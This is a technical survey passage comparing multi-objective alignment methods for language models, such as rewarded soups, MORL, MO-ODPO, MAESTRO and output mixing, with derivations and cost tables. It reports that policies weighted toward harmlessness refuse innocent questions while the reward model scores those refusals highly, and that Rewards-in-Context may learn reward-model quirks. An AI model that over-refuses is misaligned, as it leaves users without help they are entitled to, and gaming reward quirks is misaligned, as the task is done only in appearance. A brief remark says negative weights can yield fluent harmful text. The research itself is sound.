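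In *Persona-judge*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), one copy of a model proposes tokens under one preference and another copy accepts or rejects them under a second, with no training. The paper's figures for Personalized Soups on helpfulness and harmlessness add no new evidence about the soups, because they are identical to those in *PAD*, down to the −0.72, and the two papers share several authors.

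None of this repeats the comparison that mattered most in 2023, since neither *PAD* nor *Persona-judge* includes Prompted MORL or human judges.

In *Spectral Souping*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) also use Personalized Soups as a baseline and try to supply the theory it lacks. For a given reward, the best policy under a KL penalty adds a correction to the starting model's score for each possible next token. Chow and colleagues assume that every reward is a linear function of the features the starting model computes from the text, and prove that the corrections are then linear in those features too. A weighted sum of a few experts' corrections can therefore replace the correction a new user needs. If the experts cover enough directions, the mixture matches that user's ideal policy.

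The assumption about rewards is strong, and the guarantee is limited even when it holds. As Chow and colleagues point out, the bound on lost reward doesn't fall to zero when the experts cover every direction. The proof also applies only to corrections added at the model's output. It doesn't extend to Personalized Soups, which averages adapters inside the network, where a change in one layer alters the next layer's input.

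## Helpfulness against harmlessness: cost and quality beside multi-objective training

Personalized Soups mostly combined compatible preferences, such as brevity and friendliness. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more often, and much of the later research on training language models with several rewards uses this pair. That research has also produced methods that train a single model on all the rewards at once, so soups now need to be compared with them on compute as well as quality.

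### Rewards that really conflict

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an experiment that several later teams have reused in whole or in part. It starts from Llama-2 7B and uses prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which holds about 160,000 prompts with answers. Three reward models from Hugging Face score the answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The first two are GPT-2 models trained on the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's human comparisons, and the third is a humour classifier. For each setting of the preference weights, the model answers 2,000 test prompts, and its average scores give one point on the front.

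Rame and colleagues had used the same data for their assistant task, but their reward models all rated the adequacy of an answer. In the newer test bed, the rewards conflict. Lee and colleagues measured this on answers from a model trained on neither reward. The helpfulness and harmlessness models agreed on which of two answers was better only 26% of the time, while unrelated scorers would agree 50% of the time. Humour and helpfulness agreed 38% of the time. On Reddit summaries, a GPT-2 quality scorer and a BART faithfulness detector, the pairing Rame and colleagues used, agreed 44% of the time, so the rewards conflicted little in the summary task that first made soups look good.

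### Soups against separate MORL policies

Yang and colleagues trained MORL policies at five preference weights (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1) and compared them with soups of two PPO-trained experts, mixed in steps of 0.1. They paired helpfulness with harmlessness and with humour, and MORL consistently beat the soups on both pairs.

The two fronts share their end points, so the difference comes from the three MORL policies in between. A front drawn from fewer points usually looks worse, and MORL's front was better with about half as many points, which strengthens the result. The comparison rests on plotted curves, though, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

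The difference in compute is clearer. The five MORL runs took 1,477 GPU-hours and the two experts took 623, about 300 per run in both cases. A developer would need roughly 850 more GPU-hours to get MORL's better results in the middle of the Pareto front.

Other tests suggest the loss can be small. In the *PAD* comparison, MORL's reward scores were equal to or only slightly higher than the soup's, and *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* found merged models close to directly trained ones on average.

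Merged experts did less well against MORL on newer models and other tasks. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, compared merged experts with sets of five MORL policies on Alibaba's Qwen models. Training used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. One task was maths problems with formatting instructions, with one reward for the answer and another for following the instructions. On this task, a set of MORL policies had the highest hypervolume of all the baselines, including merged experts, on the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter models.

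### Target scores in the prompt

Yang and colleagues' method, Rewards-in-Context, uses supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The developer scores every answer in the training data with all the reward models, puts the rewards on a common scale, and writes the scores into the prompt to one decimal place. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write answers that earn those scores. Bad answers are useful too, since they teach the model what goes with a low score.

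Few answers in the data score well on two opposed rewards, so a second stage produces more. The developer prompts the model with the maximum score on every reward except one, and a random score on that one. The reward models score its answers, and the developer discards any that fall below a threshold on every reward. The model then trains on the rest, together with the original answers that pass the same filter.

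When the model is in use, the developer must convert a user's preference weights into target scores. With N rewards, any reward with a weight of at least 1/N gets its maximum score as the target. A reward with a smaller weight μ gets a target a fraction Nμ of the way from its minimum to its maximum. For a user who weights helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3, the prompt contains the maximum helpfulness score and a harmlessness score 60% of the way up its range. At equal weights, both targets are at the maximum. A linear mapping from weights to targets worked worse.

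Yang and colleagues found that Rewards-in-Context gave a better Pareto front than both MORL and soups on the two assistant pairs. It used 153 GPU-hours, about a quarter of what the soups needed. Lee and colleagues later found the opposite on a similar test, which used the same reward models but took its prompts from BeaverTails, a set of 30,000 training examples with harmful requests. There the soups had the larger hypervolume, 8.79 against 6.60, and Rewards-in-Context took slightly more compute to train.

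Lee and colleagues also rescored all the methods' existing answers with reward models not used in training. The front for Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the others, although it had looked reasonable under the original reward models. They suspect that fine-tuning on a reward model's scores teaches the language model to match that reward model's quirks more than to meet the goal the scores are meant to measure, which is a serious weakness if it holds generally.

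### Multi-objective DPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, kept one policy per preference, as in MORL, but made each policy cheaper to train. They extended DPO to several goals. Under the KL penalty, the best policy π for the weighted reward μ₁R₁ + μ₂R₂ satisfies

β·log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = μ₁R₁(x, y) + μ₂R₂(x, y) + a constant for each prompt

Call the left side ℓ(y). Anyone who knows the policy and R₂ can then work out R₁, up to the constant. Suppose people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ for helpfulness, the first reward. The constant cancels, and

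R₁(y⁺) − R₁(y⁻) = ( ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻) − μ₂·[R₂(y⁺) − R₂(y⁻)] ) / μ₁

Substituting this difference into the usual reward-model loss, −log σ(R₁(y⁺) − R₁(y⁻)), trains the language model directly. Only the second reward needs its own reward model, and the policy does not need to generate answers during training.

Zhou and colleagues report that multi-objective DPO matched or beat existing methods on safety and long answers to questions, with a third of MORL's compute. If that saving applies to each policy, training models for six preferences takes about as much compute as training the two experts for a rewarded soup, and an eleven-point grid takes nearly twice as much. Multi-objective DPO therefore suits a developer who wants a handful of fixed models.

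It also shares a problem with weighted sums. Chen and colleagues point out in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* that when two goals push the parameters in opposing directions, adding their updates favours one goal at the other's expense, however carefully the developer tunes the weights. Soups avoid this conflict during training, because each expert trains on a single reward, but it appears when the developer merges the experts.

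### One policy for every preference

Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, trained a preference-conditioned policy with a method called MO-ODPO. For each training prompt, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw preference weights at random, rounded to one decimal place.
2. Write them in front of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2".
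3. Sample two answers from the current policy and score both with every reward model.
4. Add up each answer's scores using the drawn weights, and label the answer with the higher total as the preferred one.
5. Update the policy with the DPO loss.

Suppose the first answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the second scores 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the first has the higher weighted reward, 0.76 to 0.48. With the weights swapped, the second does, 0.72 to 0.34. Training includes both cases, so the policy learns to write differently depending on the weights in its prompt.

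Gupta and colleagues compared MO-ODPO, which trains a single policy, with soups of two experts on PaLM 2, an older Google model. They trained the single policy for two passes through the data and each expert for one, so both methods used the same compute. On Anthropic's data and on Reddit summaries, MO-ODPO dominated soups of experts trained by reinforcement learning. It did not dominate soups of experts trained with online DPO, which reached the highest score on each single reward and had a very wide front. But these soups gave a worse trade-off in the middle of the front, because each expert had become bad at the other's goal.

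The two kinds of soup used the same merging method and differed only in how their experts were trained, so the gap between them comes from that training. When a paper reports a weak result for soups, the main cause may be weak experts.

Conditioned policies can also fail by learning to ignore the preference weights in their prompts, whereas changing a soup's mixing weights always changes its parameters. Gupta and colleagues found that this failure depends on which preferences are used in training. On Anthropic's data, training mostly on extreme weights produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. On the summaries, training mostly on balanced weights produced a policy that behaved much the same at every setting. Lee and colleagues rebuilt MO-ODPO on Llama-2 7B, and its front stayed collapsed even with further training. They put this down to their own set-up,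 since the original work trained a larger model and changed all of its parameters.

MAESTRO adjusts the mix of preferences during training. It alternates between making the preferences on which the current policy scores worst more likely to be sampled and training the policy with PPO on the weighted reward. The prompt states the weights in words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

The table gives average hypervolumes over five training seeds, with higher values better. The soups' results varied little between seeds, by 0.14 at most. Panacea, the other method compared with soups here, embeds the preference weights in the LoRA layers.

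| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |

Rewarded soups did clearly worse than MAESTRO but better than both older single-model methods on the two assistant pairs. So training one model on every preference is not enough by itself to beat averaging the weights of separately trained models. MAESTRO also did better on its worst-served preference, with a weighted reward of 0.76 on the harmless–helpful pair, against 0.29 for soups.

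Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, reached a similar result on Anthropic's data with Qwen3-4B. In their method, a small second network sets preference weights for each training prompt, and the policy learns from its own best-scoring answers. After one training run, their front had much the same shape as the soups' front but higher scores. On Reddit summaries, with a smaller model, the two methods were about level on one pair of rewards.

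### Training the merged model itself

Rewarded soups does not train the interpolated model that a user receives. Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Wang, Kidambi and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains such mixtures while still averaging parameters. As Gupta and colleagues describe it, CLP has separate parameters for each objective, as a soup does. During training it draws random preference weights, merges the parameters in those proportions, and improves the merged model on the rewards weighted the same way. Sharing some of the parameters between objectives saved memory with little loss. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the preference weights act on the attention layers.

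Karouzos and Aletras tested a recent version of the same idea, called LambdaMix. It gives each objective one LoRA adapter on a frozen model, so a layer's parameters are

W₀ + (α/r)·(λ₁B₁A₁ + λ₂B₂A₂)

where r is the adapters' rank and α a fixed scaling constant. This is the formula for a soup of LoRA experts. The difference is that the same λ also sets how much each reward counts in the update, and λ varies during training. Training starts at equal weights and gradually spreads to the extremes.

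On PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of safety prompts, some LambdaMix setting dominated every setting of every baseline in helpfulness and harmlessness, including the merged experts, when tested with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, while the equal-weight policy from the stronger MORL set scored 5.04 and 7.75. A single LambdaMix run beat five separate MORL runs on both goals, so a soup that matches MORL may still be some way from the best trade-offs.

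Karouzos and Aletras also tested which part of the training produces the gain.

| What varied during training | Hypervolume | Range of helpfulness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing weights and reward weights together | 0.874 | 1.93 |
| Mixing weights only | 0.814 | 0.12 |
| Reward weights only | 0.796 | 0.14 |
| Neither | 0.820 | 0.12 |

If the reward weights stay equal while the mixture varies, every mixture trains towards the same compromise, and changing λ afterwards has almost no effect. If the mixture stays fixed, the two adapters never specialize. A soup avoids both problems by training at the two extremes, where the mixture matches the reward, but the mixtures in between get no training.

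The advantage isn't universal. On Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes between several adapters had a higher hypervolume. In a third task, where models rewrote comments without revealing personal details, plain interpolation between two experts stayed competitive at some settings on the 9-billion-parameter model. Karouzos and Aletras tested only two objectives at a time.

### What each method costs

The table compares costs for N rewards and P preferences. The GPU-hours are for two rewards and come from Yang and colleagues for Anthropic's data and from Lee and colleagues for BeaverTails.

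| Method | Training runs | GPU-hours, Anthropic data | GPU-hours, BeaverTails | Models stored | Passes per token | A new preference needs | A new reward needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORL | P | 1,477 (P = 5) | 102 (P = 11) | P | 1 | one run | a run for each new combination |
| Multi-objective DPO | P, cheaper ones | – | – | P | 1 | one run | a reward model and a run for each new combination |
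| Rewarded soups | N | 623 | 18.5 | N | 1 | new mixing weights | one run |
| Mixing the experts' outputs | N | as for soups | as for soups | N | N | new mixing weights | one run |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 153 | 20.1 | 1 | 1 | a new prompt | rescored data and a new run |
| Weights in the prompt (MO-ODPO, MAESTRO) | 1 | – | 9.0 (MAESTRO) | 1 | 1 | a new prompt | usually a new run |
| Weights in the parameters (CLP, Panacea, LambdaMix) | 1 | – | 20.4 (Panacea) | 1, plus small additions | 1 | new mixing weights | a new run for all objectives |

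Rewards-in-Context used a quarter as many GPU-hours as soups on Anthropic's set but slightly more on BeaverTails. Much of this difference probably comes from the size of the datasets. Rewards-in-Context trained for 20,000 steps in its first stage in both studies, while Lee and colleagues' PPO runs made one pass through the data. BeaverTails has about a fifth as many training examples as Anthropic's set, so PPO needed much less compute there, but Rewards-in-Context didn't.

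MAESTRO, the strongest conditioned policy, takes 9 GPU-hours, about as many as one expert, so rewarded soups now need twice as much compute for two rewards. With more rewards the ratio should grow, unless the single policy needs longer training to learn them all. LambdaMix needed 32,000 generated answers in training, compared with 64,000 for two merged experts and 160,000 for five MORL policies.

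Storage matters less than it looks in the table, because the adapters are small relative to the model. Two adapters for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model have 13.2 million parameters in total, about 0.15% of the model, and the five MORL adapters have 33.1 million.

Gupta and colleagues list soups as needing more compute to run, although a merged model uses the same compute per token as an ordinary one. They have in mind a service where every query has different preference weights, so the server must merge a new model each time. With LoRA, the server can use less compute by keeping the adapters separate and adding their outputs inside each layer. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and two adapters of rank 64, this adds about 6% to the arithmetic. The objection is much stronger when fine-tuning has changed every parameter or when there are dozens of objectives.

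Soups remain the easiest method to extend to a new reward, since the existing experts stay as they are. In LambdaMix each adapter learns from all the rewards, so adding one means retraining the adapters together. It is less clear whether policies that read their reward weights from the prompt need retraining. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the prompt to ask for humour and helpfulness, and got most of a front without further training. Prompting the starting model in the same way moved its answers only a fifth to a quarter as far.

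### How fair the comparisons are

Nearly all of these papers propose a new method and use soups as a baseline. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) does too, comparing its method with soups, Rewards-in-Context and MO-ODPO on a safety task. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's, which can bias these comparisons against soups. The same bias would favor soups in *Rewarded soups*, where Rame and colleagues tuned the MORL baseline themselves.

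Results that don't involve a team's own method deserve more trust. Yang and colleagues had little to gain from finding that MORL beat soups, and Lee and colleagues had little to gain from finding that soups beat Rewards-in-Context and Panacea. Gupta and colleagues reported that soups of DPO-trained experts did well, even though this kept MO-ODPO from a clear win. Baselines can still be at a disadvantage when shared settings suit another method better. Lee and colleagues partly checked for this by training MAESTRO and the strongest soup variant at three learning rates, and MAESTRO stayed ahead at each.

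Most of the scores come from the same reward models the policies trained on, and the harmlessness model in the shared test bed has a known flaw. When the preference weights favour harmlessness, policies trained on Anthropic's data refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Lee and colleagues found that the harmlessness model used in training scores these refusals highly, while a separate harmlessness model scores them badly. So at the harmless end of these fronts, a policy with a higher harmlessness score may be less useful without being any safer. The problem affects soups, MORL and conditioned policies, but it didn't arise on BeaverTails, where refusing is usually right.

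MAESTRO kept its lead when Lee and colleagues switched to the separate reward models. Gupta and colleagues used the language model Gemini 1.0 Ultra as an outside judge of 1,000 answers, with the two objectives weighted 0.8 and 0.2, then the reverse. MO-ODPO won more often than every baseline, by 3 to 15%. Its closest rival was a policy trained by reinforcement learning with the weights in its prompt, which suggests that the judge also preferred conditioned policies to soups. The test covers only these two weightings, both far from equal.

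Adding a point to a front can increase its hypervolume but never reduce it. Karouzos and Aletras scored LambdaMix at eleven settings but plotted their merged experts as separate markers rather than as a line across settings. If they scored fewer than eleven mixtures, the soups' hypervolume would be too low.

How well a soup serves a given user also depends on the mixing weights λ that the developer chooses. Later papers generally set λ equal to the user's preference weights μ, while Rame and colleagues also searched for the best λ on held-out prompts. This choice hardly affects hypervolume, which covers all the soups regardless of which user receives them. It greatly affects the score for the worst-served preference, so MAESTRO's lead of 0.76 to 0.29 could partly reflect poor mixing weights for the soups.

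The fronts also leave out the KL penalty. Policies usually earn more reward the further they move from the starting model, and averaging cancels part of what each expert learnt, which keeps a soup closer to that model than a MORL policy trained with the same β. The soups would probably trail MORL by less on reward minus penalty, which is what PPO maximises. When Lee and colleagues loosened the penalty for MAESTRO, its front improved, although those runs also relaxed a second limit on how far the policy could move.

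### Why studies disagree about MORL

Rame and colleagues found that soups roughly matched MORL on text, but Yang and colleagues found that they didn't. The most obvious difference between the studies is that the rewards conflicted far more in Yang and colleagues' 2024 test bed.

The studies also differed in how many MORL policies they trained. Rame and colleagues trained one, at equal weights, for most of their 2023 text tasks, while Yang and colleagues trained three between the extremes. Yang and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on the preferred answers in the task's own data, whereas Rame and colleagues started from a general instruction-following model.

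Answer length may contribute, since experts can diverge more over a longer answer. The 2023 soups generated at most 32 tokens, while Lee and colleagues and Xu and colleagues allowed 128 on the assistant task.

Opposed rewards can't be the whole explanation, because soups also did badly on Lee and colleagues' summary task, where the two rewards barely conflict. The soups reached only 62% of MAESTRO's hypervolume on that task, the same share as on humour and helpfulness and well below the 83% on harmlessness and helpfulness. Gupta and colleagues' results with two kinds of soup suggest that the experts' training may matter more than the rewards.

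Lee and colleagues came closest to a test that could settle the question. They trained eleven MORL policies on BeaverTails, one for each preference they evaluated, and rescored every method with separate reward models. They plotted the MORL front but left it out of their tables of hypervolumes over five seeds, so the tables show how far soups fall behind MAESTRO but not how far they fall behind MORL.

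## Combining the experts' outputs instead of their parameters

A developer can also combine a soup's experts without merging their parameters. Output mixing runs every expert on the same prompt, combines their predictions to choose the next token, and has them all continue from the extended text. Shi and colleagues call their version multi-objective decoding and derive it from the penalised reward that RLHF maximises. Like merging, it needs no training beyond that of the experts, so choosing between the two methods mostly means weighing quality against computing time.

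### Why the ideal mixture is a geometric mean

Output mixing starts from the same formula as multi-objective DPO, the one for the best policy under the KL penalty. For a single reward R_i, it can be written as

π_i(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( R_i(x, y)/β ) / Z_i(x)

where Z_i(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For a user with preference weights μ, the weighted sum of rewards takes the place of R_i:

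π_μ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( (μ₁R₁ + … + μ_NR_N)/β )

The first equation gives exp(R_i/β) as π_i/π₀ times a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the second raises each ratio π_i/π₀ to the power μ_i. The preference weights sum to one, so π₀ cancels, leaving

π_μ(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^μ₁ · … · π_N(y|x)^μ_N

This is a weighted geometric mean of the experts' distributions, and computing it requires no reward model. The derivation assumes that every expert is exactly optimal for its own reward and that all were trained with the same β. If one expert were trained with half the β of the others, its reward would get twice the intended weight.

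We can apply the formula to the earlier example of the humiliated employee. Suppose the answer begins "You should" and only three next words are possible. The experts have equal weights, so the geometric mean of their probabilities for "expose" is √(0.72 × 0.02) = 0.12. The means for the three words add up to 0.50, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities that add up to 1.

| Next word | Helpful expert | Harmless expert | Geometric mean | Renormalized | Arithmetic mean |
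|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expose | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| document | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| forgive | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The geometric mean favours "document" because neither expert gives it a very low probability, and a very low probability from either expert nearly rules a word out. The arithmetic mean ranks "document" last. Sampling from it is equivalent to picking one of the two experts with equal probability for this word, so each expert's top word remains likely. If the answer ended with this word, the arithmetic mixture would score 0.14β less than the geometric one on reward minus penalty, whatever the starting model's probabilities were.

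The geometric mean isn't always the better choice. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) reports that averaging probabilities beat averaging logits when the experts specialised in different tasks. A likely reason is that only one expert gives the right answer a high probability, and the other experts' low probabilities pull the geometric mean down more than the arithmetic mean. If "expose" were the only correct word in the table, the arithmetic mean would give it a probability of 0.37 and the geometric mean 0.24.

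### Mixing one token at a time

The formula applies to whole answers, but it is infeasible to renormalize over every possible answer. Shi and colleagues therefore apply it to the next token, which changes the result. For example, suppose both experts start with A half the time and B half the time. They agree on how to finish after A, but after B one expert continues with C 90% of the time and D 10%, while the other does the reverse.

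The geometric means of the experts' probabilities for whole answers are 0.5 for A and √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 for each of BC and BD. After renormalization, the ideal policy opens with A 62.5% of the time. Combining the experts token by token gives A and B 50% each as the first token, because the first-step probabilities don't reflect the experts' disagreement after B.

In practice, Shi and colleagues use beam search instead of sampling. It keeps several partial answers and ranks them by the mixed score of everything written so far. With two beams it would find that A is better. They ran it with one beam, so it took the top-scoring token at every step, and they acknowledge that working at the token level may hurt performance. Their guarantee covers only the complete answer with the highest mixed score, which is at least as likely under the starting model as any other answer with at least as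 much weighted reward.

Always taking the top token also makes the method hard to compare with soups, because it doesn't define a distribution to sample from. The KL divergence from the starting model therefore couldn't be measured, and the paper gives example answers instead. Without that measurement, we can't rule out that some of output mixing's extra reward comes from moving further from the starting model.

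### The formal case against averaging parameters

The three-answer network described earlier illustrates a broader theorem by Shi and colleagues. For the KL penalty and many alternatives, there is some combination of network, rewards and preference weights for which no soup is optimal, even when every expert is perfect. The theorem rules out a guarantee that soups are always optimal, but it doesn't imply that they usually lose much, and the loss in the three-answer network was small.

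Soups fail even for a single linear layer under many penalties other than the usual KL penalty. Averaging the layer's parameters always gives the geometric mean of the experts' distributions, which is the right mixture only under the usual penalty. If the penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the policy, the right mixture is closer to a harmonic mean.

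The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because output mixing is also optimal only when the experts are perfect and the mixing is applied to whole answers. Shi and colleagues bound the loss from imperfect experts by 2β·exp(C)·L, where L is the largest error in any answer's log-probability and C limits how far the experts are from the starting model. Errors add up over an answer, so an error of 0.05 per token over 100 tokens could make L as large as 5. The bound would then be at least 10β, which is too loose to be reassuring.

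Another of their results applies to both soups and output mixing. Suppose there are four possible answers. Answer A scores 1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and B scores the reverse. One of C and D scores 0.5 on both rewards, and the other scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, the helpful expert always writes A and the harmless expert always writes B, whichever of C and D scores higher. No method that uses only the experts can therefore identify the good compromise.

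With a penalty, the experts keep some probability on the answers they don't prefer, and those probabilities provide the missing information. At β = 0.1, the helpful expert would write the compromise about 0.7% as often as A if both were equally likely under the starting model. So experts trained with almost no penalty may score well on their own rewards but still combine badly.

### How much better than soups

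The paper's main result is a 12.8% higher reward than soups when three goals are weighted equally. The test used Yang and colleagues' set-up, with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Both methods set λ = μ. The table gives the weighted reward for all ten mixed preferences. The last column gives the best single expert's score, calculated from the same results.

| Weights: helpful, harmless, humour | Output mixing | Soup | Best single expert |
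|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 |

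Output mixing does better in seven rows and the soup in three. The 12.8% is the relative difference between 0.44 and 0.39, and a percentage means little for reward scores, which have no natural zero. Neither method is better on every reward in any row, because the soup is always more helpful but less harmless and less funny. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the same weights produce different trade-offs in the two methods.

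In the last column, one expert alone beats both mixtures in every row. Leaving out the KL penalty probably hurts the mixtures here, as it did soups in the comparisons with MORL. The mixtures do avoid very low scores on individual rewards. With equal weights, output mixing's lowest score on any reward is 0.15 and the soup's is 0.22, while every expert scores −0.11 or worse on at least one reward. A user who wants no goal neglected therefore has a reason to mix, even though a single expert gives the highest weighted sum.

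With two rewards at a time, output mixing gave a better Pareto front than rewarded soups on each pair of these goals, though it trailed multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) on harmlessness and humour. On Reddit summaries, it generally outperformed both methods.

The clearest failure of soups came on HelpSteer, a set of prompts with ratings on five qualities. Shi and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral-7B experts for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, deliberately stopping early, and mixed them with equal weights. Averaged over all five qualities, output mixing scored 59.5 and the soup 57.8, while the experts scored between 57.0 and 59.0. When one alternative replaced the KL penalty, the soup scored below every expert on all three trained rewards, which violates Hypothesis 1. With that penalty, output mixing scored 56.4 and the soup 51.7. The test used only 200 prompts, but the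 soup was behind output mixing on the overall average under all four penalties.

In a smaller test on T5-large, with experts for relevance and factuality, the two methods did about equally well. Applying the sign flip described earlier to the last two layers of one expert made the soups clearly worse. Output mixing is unaffected by this change because it doesn't combine the experts' parameters.

For the same reason, output mixing can combine models of different sizes if they share a tokenizer. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two general 13-billion-parameter models. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a programming test and 44 on maths problems, while the coding model alone scored 41.7 and 33. But one of the larger models alone scored 49.5 on maths, and with equal weights the mixture's programming score fell to 22.0, lower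 than that of any of the three models.

Output mixing also tolerates negative weights better. With a weight of 3 on a helpful expert and −2 on a harmless one, the soup only repeated a single word, while output mixing still produced fluent and increasingly harmful text. Anyone who can run a harmless expert alongside another expert can therefore use it to make a harmful model.

### Mixing the steps of a diffusion model

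Image models have a close counterpart. Each denoising step draws the next image from a normal distribution with some mean m and variance v. A weighted geometric mean of normal distributions is again normal, so the mixture has an exact formula at every step:

1/v = μ₁/v₁ + … + μ_N/v_N

m = v · ( μ₁m₁/v₁ + … + μ_Nm_N/v_N )

Suppose that, for one pixel, one expert predicts a brightness of 1 with variance 1 and another predicts 3 with variance 4. At equal weights the mixture has mean 1.4 and variance 1.6, so its mean is closer to that of the expert with the lower variance. If the variances are equal, the formula reduces to averaging the means, which is the rule in Cheng and colleagues' *Diffusion Blend*.

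Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) prove in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that this mixture is optimal, with no approximation error, for their own objective, which values each step by how good the final image would be, on average, if the starting model finished it. The proof doesn't cover their experiment, because the experts were trained with DPOK, an established method that rewards the images an expert finishes itself. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier method, DeRaDiff, used the same sampling procedure without a proof.

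They tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 25 prompts and 32 images per prompt. The table gives the ImageReward score first and the VILA score second. The starting model scored 0.22 and −0.15.

| Weight on ImageReward | Soup | Mixed denoising steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24, 0.37 | 0.40, 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.38, 0.04 | 0.61, 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.65, −0.12 | 0.65, 0.02 |

At equal weights, the soup achieved 44% of the mixture's average gain over the starting model. The advantage of output mixing is much clearer here than in the language tests, and it agrees with Cheng and colleagues' results on the same starting model. However, the two experts used different amounts of noise during generation. The denoising mixture has a rule for combining these amounts, but the paper doesn't specify which setting the soup used, and a poor choice could have hurt the soup's result.

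### The price, and ways to lower it

Mixing denoising steps took 10.14 seconds per image, compared with 5.08 for the soup, because both experts have to run at every step. Language models likewise need one forward pass per expert for each token. The experts can run in parallel, but that needs more hardware.

Memory use is easier to reduce. Three full 7-billion-parameter models take about 42 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but experts trained with LoRA can share one copy of the starting model and add only their small adapters. Each expert still needs its own forward pass, because the experts' internal activations differ after the first adapted layer.

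To reduce compute for large models, Shi and colleagues suggest training small experts, then multiplying the large model's token probabilities by the ratio of the mixed small experts' probabilities to those of the small model they started from. Each token then takes one pass through the large model and several through small ones.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Merge and Guide*, argue that output mixing relies too heavily on the experts' fixed abilities and takes more time and memory. Their method merges parameters twice, first to build a base model for the user's preferences and then to build a guide that adjusts the base model's token scores. The merged guide replaces a separate one for each reward. Xie and colleagues report better fronts than both soups and output mixing, which suggests that the two approaches work well together, although they were evaluating their own method.

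A third place to combine experts is inside the network. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, add the experts' adapter outputs together at every layer, using mixing weights that a small extra network computes from the text so far. They cite a 2025 comparison in which combining activations beat both averaging parameters and mixing logits. With fixed weights, adding the outputs of ordinary LoRA adapters in a linear layer is exactly a soup, so any advantage over soups must come from letting the weights vary between layers and contexts. Kong and colleagues report that their method had the best hypervolume among the adjustable methods they tested on all three tasks. It keeps a single shared base model, but the extra network needs its own training.

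## Bone Soup and Iterative Rewarded Soups: training better experts

Output mixing and learned merging use the experts as they are. Two methods from 2025 change how the experts are trained but still average their parameters, which takes little compute. Bone Soup trains each expert on a mixture of all the rewards. Iterative Rewarded Soups pauses training at regular intervals, merges the experts and restarts them all from the merged model. Both methods are meant to reach a better compromise between the rewards, but they are somewhat less convenient than the original method.

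### What an expert misses by training on one reward

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, begin with a model that has only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

R₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

R₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

An expert trained on R₁ ends at (1, 1), and one trained on R₂ ends at (3, −1). For a user who weights the rewards equally, the best policy is (2, −0.6), which is closer to R₂'s peak because R₂ is four times as sensitive to y as R₁. The equal soup is at (2, 0) and has a weighted reward of −3.5, compared with −2.6 for the best policy.

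Each expert was trained without any information about the other reward. Xie and colleagues therefore train two "backbone" models, one on 0.6R₁ + 0.4R₂ and the other on 0.4R₁ + 0.6R₂. These end at (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Their average, (2, −0.58), scores within 0.001 of the best policy.

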